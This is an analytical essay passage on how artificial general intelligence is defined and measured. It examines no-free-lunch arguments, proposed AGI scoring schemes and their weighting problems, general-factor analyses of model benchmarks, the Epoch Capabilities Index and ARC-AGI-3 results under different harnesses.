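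So nobody can look up a person's universal intelligence. The formula still clarifies the dispute, because it makes universality a matter of degree. An ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer could run, has the highest possible score. Humans score lower, as every physical system must, and the formula has no threshold above which an agent counts as general.

### No free lunch

LeCun thinks mathematics rules out a completely general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, all learners are equally good at predicting new examples from ones they have seen, when their performance is averaged over all possible problems.

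*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds, and all were bad. Each of the other two could be tasty or bad, which leaves four possibilities. One predictor follows the pattern and expects both to be bad, while a contrarian expects both to be tasty.

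| The truth about the two untasted bowls | Correct predictions, pattern-follower | Correct predictions, contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 2 | 0 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 out of 2 (50%) | 1 out of 2 (50%) |

Any other way of predicting also averages 50%. It is entirely right in one of the four cases, entirely wrong in another and half right in the other two. The same holds with more bowls and more features, so no learner beats a coin toss when we average over every possible set of answers.

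Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against any definition of AGI that covers all computable tasks. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it.

The problem is that the average in the bottom row of the table gives the world in which six bad bowls precede two good ones as much weight as the world in which the pattern continues. Accepting those weights means assuming that the first six bowls are no evidence about the next. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under equal weights, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early response to Wolpert that calls this a random universe "in which learning is impossible", so it is unsurprising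 that all learners are equally good in it.

Wolpert stressed that he was not claiming the methods were equivalent in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he emphasised that how well a method generalises depends on how closely its built-in assumptions match the real world.

The version of the theorem that Goldfeder and colleagues cite is about optimisation, the search for the best solution, and its conditions are equally demanding. One example is searching for the highest point in a landscape. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the original result holds for a set of equally likely landscapes only if, for each landscape in the set, the set also contains every other landscape made by shuffling the same heights among the locations. In real landscapes, neighbouring points tend to have similar heights,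 so the condition fails and walking uphill is a sensible way to search. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

A weaker claim holds without any assumption about equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say roughly that, for any method that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such learner needs a built-in bias towards one kind of pattern, and that bias will mislead it in some situation. LeCun is therefore right that no learner can be good at everything.

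He is also right that any learner can handle only a small share of all possible problems. With 20 unseen yes-or-no cases, there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and any given set of predictions gets at least 18 of the 20 right for only 211 of them, or about one in 5,000. The share shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. But almost all of those sets of answers have no pattern. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun likewise says that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. It is odd to count failing to predict a run of coin tosses as a blind spot, since every machine we could build would fail too.

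The energy argument has a similar gap. A system with infinitely many possible tasks doesn't have to divide its effort equally. It can put half its effort into the most important task, a quarter into the next, an eighth into the one after, and never run out. Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally in this way. When critics used the no-free-lunch theorem against them, they replied that it does not apply because they never assumed that all environments were equally likely.

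### General without being universal

Machines can do well on some highly structured problems that people can't solve well, such as playing chess at the level of the best engines or, as DeepMind's AlphaFold program showed, predicting the shape of a protein. Human intelligence has limits that come from our history as a species, and we are probably bad at noticing some of them.

Human intelligence can be specialised and still be called general, because in ordinary use the word is comparative. A general store doesn't stock everything, and a general practitioner sends patients to a surgeon when they need an operation. We call them general because they cover much more than a shoe shop or an eye clinic. Goertzel used the word in this sense when he adopted the name AGI, while admitting that no real intelligence would ever be totally general. LeCun and his co-authors show that human intelligence isn't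 universal, which Hassabis had already granted, but their conclusion follows only if "general" means "universal".

The comparative sense leaves one problem, which their chess example illustrates. How broad somebody's abilities are depends on how well they must do each thing for it to count. Nearly everybody can learn chess if playing a legal game is enough, but nobody can if the standard is that of the best engines. The same is true of arithmetic and a growing list of other skills. If the best available performer sets the standard, people will look narrower as machines improve, even though the people have not changed. So a claim that a system is general needs to specify both the range of tasks and the level of performance required. This is a reason to define AGI carefully, not to think the idea incoherent.

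### Three tests and a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three tests for a definition of the field's goal. It must be feasible, so that a real system could meet it. It must be consistent, so that if it is presented as general, it is general. And researchers must be able to measure progress towards it. In a table, Goldfeder and colleagues find that each of seven well-known definitions fails at least one of these tests.

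The table contains OpenAI's wording about "economically valuable work" twice. One entry correctly credits OpenAI's Charter and faults the definition as impossible to assess. The other faults the same words as inconsistent and wrongly credits them to Morris and her DeepMind colleagues, whose own proposal was a scheme of levels from Emerging to Superhuman. The authors also say that Legg and Hutter chose the term "universal intelligence" because human intelligence is "far too limited". In the original, Legg and Hutter use that phrase to criticise a way of judging machines, not the human mind. They thought that calling machines intelligent when they show properties we associate with human intelligence was too limited and too centred on people.

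Some of the verdicts are also questionable. The authors call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could perform well in every computable environment. But the formula gives a score, which can be useful even if no system can reach the maximum. They also call another definition from Morris's team infeasible, although the part they quote requires only "a wide range of tasks".

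For four of the seven entries, the stated failure is inconsistency, which in practice means that the definition refers to human abilities or useful work but uses the word "general". Renaming the goal "human-level AI" removes this objection. LeCun does this in *Learning Abstractions*, where he says that people really mean human-level AI when they talk about AGI. He describes it as systems with all the capabilities of humans and perhaps better ones in some domains, which is a usable definition.

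The authors expect readers to call this a quarrel about words, and they answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe humans are general may set out to imitate them and neglect the many valuable things humans can't do. That danger is real, but AlphaFold, the authors' main example, doesn't illustrate it very well. It was a triumph of specialisation, as they say, but it came from a company whose declared aim was AGI, and Hassabis co-authored the AlphaFold paper.

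Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure progress by how fast the system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the label "general" and his use of humans as the benchmark.

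Focusing on learning has a practical advantage, because nobody could test every possible skill. But the no-free-lunch theorem still applies, since it is about learners. SAI avoids the problem because it is restricted to tasks that humans can do or that have some use, and a definition of AGI can include the same restriction.

The authors also leave "utility" undefined and say that their argument doesn't depend on the choice, but their measurement does. If one system learns laboratory work faster and another learns household chores faster, the verdict depends on how much each kind of task counts, just as it does for any machine with uneven abilities. The human benchmark also remains, since telling whether a system exceeds humans at a task requires finding out how well humans do it.

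Having specialised parts within one system differs from having a separate system for each job. Goldfeder and colleagues want separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry, because training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. They grant that training on related tasks can help. They also regard models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as an admission that generality doesn't work. But one could just as well call such a model a general system with specialised parts, which also fairly describes a brain.

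SAI sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. A machine that could learn to outdo people at every human task would, once it had learned them, also satisfy OpenAI's definition and the cognitive ones. LeCun does not take human specialisation to put such machines out of reach. He says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science, and he prefers the term artificial superintelligence because it assumes nothing about human minds. He does call predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", though that is because he thinks large language models are the wrong technology, and he could think so even if he agreed with Hassabis about how general human intelligence is.

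## Can tests made for people tell us when a machine has general intelligence?

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a machine that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They score a machine from 0% to 100% on both the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them, with 100% meaning AGI. They argue that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, and that psychologists have spent a century learning to measure its parts. The team includes Kevin McGrew, whose CHC theory is the standard classification of human abilities, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models.

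### Ten domains at 10% each

The ten domains come from the broad abilities in CHC theory. Each is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting when a rule changes without warning.

Many of the pass marks are specific. A system earns both points for science if it would get the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which are university-level exams that American pupils take at school. The induction test uses two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver supplies the missing piece of a pattern. The AI gets the puzzles once in words and once as pictures. On each version, a score below the human median earns no points, a score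 from the median up to the 90th percentile earns one, and a score at or above the 90th percentile earns two.

To test long-term memory storage, a tester teaches the AI new material, such as names and faces, a cipher or a 3,000-word story. After the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences, the tester starts a new session and asks about the material, with search tools turned off.

The definition is a list of tasks, and anyone can mark a system on them by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this will make the definition last longer than a fixed dataset, though they accept that different markers may give different scores.

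| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that a flight is overbooked | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
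| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These results are from October 2025, so they don't cover the models of 2026 or show how much of the gap remains today. At the time, the authors thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

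Predicting when a model will score 100 by drawing a straight line through GPT-4's 27 and GPT-5's 57 would assume progress in domains where there had been none. GPT-5 gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, and those three domains held more than half of the 43 points it still lacked. Of the 30 points it gained, ten came from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored nothing, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning.

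"A Definition of AGI" leaves out movement and touch because it aims to measure the mind and not the body. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. Other important kinds of AI might arrive before AGI as the paper defines it, such as one that can create a pandemic virus or one that does all of AI research by itself. A low AGI score therefore doesn't show that a system is harmless.

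### What 57% is a percentage of

GPT-5 scored 57% on a scale where, as Hendrycks and colleagues concede, 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Full marks require a place in the top tenth on both versions of the Raven's puzzles, along with competition algebra and some multivariable calculus. Many well-educated adults would miss some of these, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5 had 57% of a typical graduate's abilities.

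We also don't know what a typical graduate would score. Burnell and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind the ten faculties, criticise earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. GPT-5 was close to graduate level overall if the median graduate would score 60%, but far below it if the median would be 90%.

The points also come in steps. Visual perception has five tasks, and a system gets two points if it can do one of them and four if it can do all five. A system that improved from one task to four would gain no points, while going from four to five would gain it two. So equal improvements in ability can raise the score by different amounts.

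### Adding up an uneven profile

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is hard to reconcile with the comparison, in "A Definition of AGI", of a mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst part. The paper acknowledges this problem. It says an AI with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and so recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

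Taking the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalizes low scores more than adding them does. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero however good the other nine scores are. If engineers raised that score to three points and changed nothing else, the ordinary total would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

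Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines many kinds of average instead of picking one. He puts each domain on a scale from 0 to 100 and uses this formula, in which s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely still. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages them. GPT-4 then gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

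The 24% depends on how Fourati handles scores of zero. When p is negative, a zero score would mean dividing by zero, so he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This is why his table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is 0%. If he had used 1% of full marks, which a marker could hardly distinguish from zero, the geometric mean would have been about 39% and the overall score about 36%.

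Fourati supports the lower figure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet and others designed to resist memorisation. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. He also applied his formula to 17 common benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. None of them tested whether a model remembers things from one session to the next, so no zero lowered the score. He acknowledges that such a figure doesn't measure progress towards AGI unless the tasks cover every essential ability.

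His method makes imbalance visible, but it can be too strict. A professor who has been deaf from birth would score close to zero for auditory processing, so her geometric mean would also be close to zero, even though she can read, write, teach and run a laboratory. Lacking an ability severely limits a mind only at tasks that can't be done without it, and no formula can identify those tasks from ten numbers.

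The equal weights can also be challenged. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable, and that they chose equal ones because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI. But equal weights aren't neutral, because how much each ability counts depends on how the abilities are grouped into domains. Regrouping them would change GPT-5's score even if its abilities stayed the same. The score would fall to 47% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics formed a single domain of school learning, and rise to 61% if the two kinds of long-term memory formed a single domain instead.

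### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

A person who repeats a list of words and numbers has to hold the list in mind, so the test reveals something about memory. A language model has the list in its input and can refer back to it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for remembering text this way, even though GPT-5 handles long documents much better. That improvement is counted under reading instead.

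Psychologists have standardised these tests so that different examiners get the same result. Aguilera Briones, in a 2026 comparison of AGI definitions, argues that this doesn't establish that an adapted test measures the same property in a machine, or that a given score means the same thing for two machines built differently. Chollet's objection about chess, that developers can produce skill with enough training data, also applies here.

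Some of the tasks are hardly tests of people. An AI earns a point for producing a short video of, say, a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no adult can do just by thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a machine does this by direct computation, but they count it as a stand-in for imagination.

Several precautions address the worry about training data. Markers can reword questions or write similar new ones, and the Raven's puzzles are private. Burnell and colleagues would go further, with secret tasks in many formats and an independent auditor for both the tasks and the results. These precautions can catch a model that has memorised the answers, but they can't show that a model which solves new puzzles uses a method that will also work on other kinds of problem.

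How useful a human test is for judging a machine depends on what we want to infer. An employer gives applicants a reasoning test to predict whether they will learn the job. A century of data supports that inference for people, but we can't assume it holds for an AI. If she wants to know whether an AI can remember a client's preferences for a week, she can test that directly, and the result is useful however the AI does it. Human tests therefore measure how well a machine does the tasks they contain, but they are much weaker evidence of what else it can do. This is a reason to test machines on more tasks than we would give a person.

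A failure can also be ambiguous, because the result may depend on which tools the machine is allowed to use. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off search when they test knowledge and memory. They regard search, and very long inputs used in place of memory, as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would leave built-in tools on, but they acknowledge that a system that looks up a historical date has shown that it can search, not that it remembers. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools. An AI that keeps notes in a file might pass a memory test under one approach and fail it under the other.

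### Which human?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine.

The published schemes support his point. Hendrycks's team compares machines with a well-educated adult, and Burnell's uses a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Levels of AGI, the DeepMind scheme that runs from Emerging to Superhuman, uses skilled adults. The choice of comparison group can change how a program ranks. Most adults can't translate Portuguese at all, so a program that knows fifty phrases would beat the median adult in most countries, but it would rank below every professional translator.

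Levels of AGI rates performance separately from breadth, so one model can have two ratings. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid. The grid rates the best language models of the time as Competent, the level of a median skilled adult, at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging as general systems. Two ratings describe a machine with uneven abilities better than a single percentage does. *Defining AI Agents* explains that Morris and her colleagues think physical skills add to a system's generality, though they aren't necessary for it. But their scheme doesn't include a set of tests, so a rating still involves a good deal of judgement.

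DeepMind's successor to that scheme, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the single level with a profile across ten faculties. So far the team has published profiles only for imaginary systems. Burnell's and Hendrycks's teams both started from research on the human mind, but their lists differ. Burnell's has separate entries for attention, social cognition and metacognition. It has no separate entry for speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks's team gives speed a tenth of the marks.

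Even with an agreed comparison group, "human level" can be a standard that most people don't meet. If it meant scoring above the median in all ten faculties, only one person in eleven would meet it, assuming that scores follow bell curves and any two faculties correlate at 0.5. A machine could fail a test of general intelligence that used this standard and still be more capable overall than many people.

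### What the theorems about AGI assume

Majumdar argues that a system is or isn't AGI only relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and computing power, so AGI isn't a property of the system alone. He lists nine conditions a system must meet, including breadth, learning within a task and accurately estimating its chance of success. He derives several theorems from this definition, but they are weaker than they sound.

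Majumdar proves that a system can count as AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof takes a task the system does well and one it does badly, imagines a world containing only the first and another containing only the second, and sets the pass marks between the system's scores on the two. A teacher could show that grades depend on the exam in the same way, by setting exams with a single question. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't tell us whether a system's status as AGI would change between two broad and realistic mixes of tasks.

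Another theorem is supposed to show that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as generally intelligent. Suppose a system qualifies if it succeeds at 95% of the tasks that come up. The proof adds a task the system fails and makes it more than 5% of the total, so the change has to be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. The change can be tiny only if the definition allows almost no failures, and people couldn't meet such a definition either.

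Majumdar derives from Rice's theorem, a classic result about what programs can determine about other programs, that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. His proof assumes that at least one system is AGI and at least one isn't, and therefore that AGI is possible. Rice's theorem also concerns programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited budgets. On a finite list of tasks, a tester could run each system until its budget ran out. Even where the theorem does apply, it doesn't rule out testing particular systems, just as engineers can check calculators although no program can decide, for every program, whether it adds numbers correctly.

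Majumdar concludes that a date for AGI has no formal meaning unless the forecaster says which tasks count and how to assess them. This is a fair demand that people can meet. Hendrycks's team mostly met it by publishing its tasks, weights and many of its pass marks.

### Marking the definitions

Aguilera Briones assesses the definitions themselves, asking how well each would serve if a regulator or a court had to rule on whether a system was AGI. He grades each definition high, partial or low on five questions: whether competent people could apply it as a test and agree on the outcome, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies if a system must set its own goals, whether the comparison group is clear, and whether the rule will mean the same thing in a few years.

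| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear comparison group | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at many tasks" | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's Charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | high | high | partial | high | partial |
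| Chollet | high | high | partial | high | partial |

He refuses to add up the grades because a total could mislead, much as a single AGI score can. The grades are his own judgments, and at least one looks generous. He gives Hendrycks's team "high" for its comparison group, even though the team's standard differs between tasks. An AI has to match a typical educated adult at listing ideas quickly, but reach the top tenth of people at Raven's puzzles.

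The definitions in the bottom two rows of the table have identical marks, but they measure different things, and a machine could meet one and not the other. A definition with good marks would be workable as a public standard, but it may not capture what people mean by general intelligence.

Aguilera Briones also records who wrote each definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. CHC theory is older than the argument about AGI, so nobody designed it to favour an AI company, but Hendrycks's team chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results. Google DeepMind wrote Levels of AGI and also builds systems that the scheme would rate. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat such an interest as proof that a definition is wrong, but he wants the threshold fixed in advance and any revision applied only to future results,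 so that no one can change the pass mark after seeing how a system has done.

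## Do AI systems have a general ability or a set of separate skills?

Researchers can look for a *g* factor in machines by treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, it makes sense to call one model more capable than another overall.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because the oldest models were never run on the newest tests and developers stop reporting results on older tests. His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five of these tests: multiple-choice exams in many subjects, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, short programming tasks, and doctoral-level science questions.

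He analysed the scores using principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point on a graph with one axis for each test. If models that are good at one test are good at all of them, the points lie close to a straight line, and we can work out nearly all of a model's scores from its place along that line. The method finds the line along which the points are most spread out, called the first component, and calculates how much of the total variation lies along it. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation for two tests whose scores correlate at 0.8, but only about 50% for two unrelated tests and about 20% for five unrelated tests.

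A single general factor explained 90% of the variation in AI systems' scores on Krakauer's five tests. The usual figure for human tests is 40–60%, so general ability seems to stand out more clearly in machines than in people.

### Why 90% is probably too high

Much of the 90% comes from progress over time. If we tested children aged five to fifteen on vocabulary and the long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything. Krakauer removed this effect by measuring how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. The first component then accounted for 77%, and all the correlations were still positive.

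The sample of nineteen models is also small, and the models are less independent than nineteen people would be, since a few companies built them using much of the same text. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in a 2024 study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They called it "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence. They thought it resembled accumulated knowledge, which Cattell called crystallised intelligence, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

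Other studies disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with a 2023 study led by Burnell, which found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that omit relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling a broad enough set of tests for people, and machines may need a different set.

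### Did the general factor fall apart?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from a second analysis, which left out the science questions and divided the models by release date. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among the four after that. By the last period, developers had introduced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise after they had all followed the same approach of larger models and more data.

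The 64% is weak evidence for this. The scores of four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually for much more. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then, so their scores on those tests differed only slightly and partly by accident. Krakauer checked his other results by shuffling the scores many times, and never found a second component larger than chance could produce. He could not run that check here because four models were too few.

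The fall from 92% to 77% on the five-test set is better evidence, though the two figures come from different groups of seven models.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he subtracted it, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he concluded that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce this result even if there were no trade-offs. It leaves roughly how far each of a model's five scores is above or below that model's own average, and those differences must add up to about zero. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

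The exceptions were competition mathematics and doctoral-level science, which still correlated at 0.59, and arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. These pairs look like the clusters of related abilities that psychologists find below *g* in people.

### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, compares the method to chess websites that give ratings to puzzles as well as players. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is:

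predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for a model with a capability of 150, 73% for one at 160 and 88% for one at 170. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results together. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

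Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, no maximum and no point marked "human". Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when OpenAI released it, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and listed Astra's previous record as 169. Epoch refits the whole scale as results come in, so old scores can change. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

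*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against treating ten points on Epoch's index as a fixed amount of intelligence, because the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Epoch says that equal steps should in theory be equally impressive, but accepts that other things we care about may not rise at the same rate as the index.

### What one number leaves out

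Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what Epoch's index misses. The first component accounts for about half of the variation in the underlying data, and every heavily weighted benchmark counts in the same direction. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models at one end of it are good at operating a computer over many steps and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. All five models at that end were Anthropic's Claude models, which is why the title calls the component "Claudiness".

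Separate indices for mathematics and software show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude are better at software than their general score implies, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. GPT-6 Astra is stronger in mathematics, where Lee gives it 170, than in software, where he gives it 164 and Fable 5.1 167. These gaps are real but small compared with the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2.

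The more serious limitation is that the index compares models only with one another. A benchmark counts as difficult if models do badly on it, however easy people find it. Most people would do little better than guess on doctoral-level science questions, yet they can solve simple visual puzzles that language models failed for years, so no single ranking of tests from easy to hard fits both people and models. The index shows that Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-5, but it does not measure how close either is to a person.

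High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Testing how a system learns

Chollet's objection, that developers can produce skill with enough training data, applies to all 41 benchmarks, so the scores could rise together without the system getting better at learning. His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills by setting problems it can't have practised.

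In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the designers try to require only basic knowledge that people share, such as the idea of an object. They keep some puzzles private so that developers can't train on them.

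The designers describe the puzzles as easy for people and hard for AI. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every puzzle without training, but a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would also have met the standard of two solvers.

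ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan how to win. The test counts actions, so a system that finds the solution by chance after thousands of moves scores lower than one that works out the game quickly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Because this excludes people who failed the level, the baseline is somewhat stricter than a typical person's performance.

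### One model, two scores

At first, AI systems did extremely badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A few months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model keep notes it writes to itself, but the rest of the model's reasoning is lost between requests. The other harness, called the provider adapter, preserves that hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, with different limits on how much it reasoned.

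| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes preserving that model's reasoning and condensing its history in the same way.

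So Astra could work out the games, but it often lost something it needed when it had to rely on its own notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since nobody erased the human players' thoughts between moves. The standard score still matters for jobs too long for any software to preserve everything, where a worker has to know what to write down.

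With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but that prediction was wrong for these games.

Newer models have scored higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon has a wider gap than Astra, scoring 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

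### Why full marks are not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had reached AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's results. Learning the benchmark's games differs from learning to manage a difficult client because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

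The test also counts only the experience a player gets inside the game, but Chollet's definition includes everything a system learned beforehand. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its use of fewer moves than a person therefore shows that it learns efficiently once trained, which is a narrower achievement than learning efficiently from the start.

Developers can also reach a high score by engineering a system for the task, as they did with chess. The winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It combined a freely available language model with software that tested possible rules, recorded what had failed and revised its answers. Frieder attributes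 the result to many design and training choices working together, so some of the credit belongs to the person who made them. Faisal mentions another model, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, that scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2, but few people would take that score to mean it was a third of the way to general intelligence.

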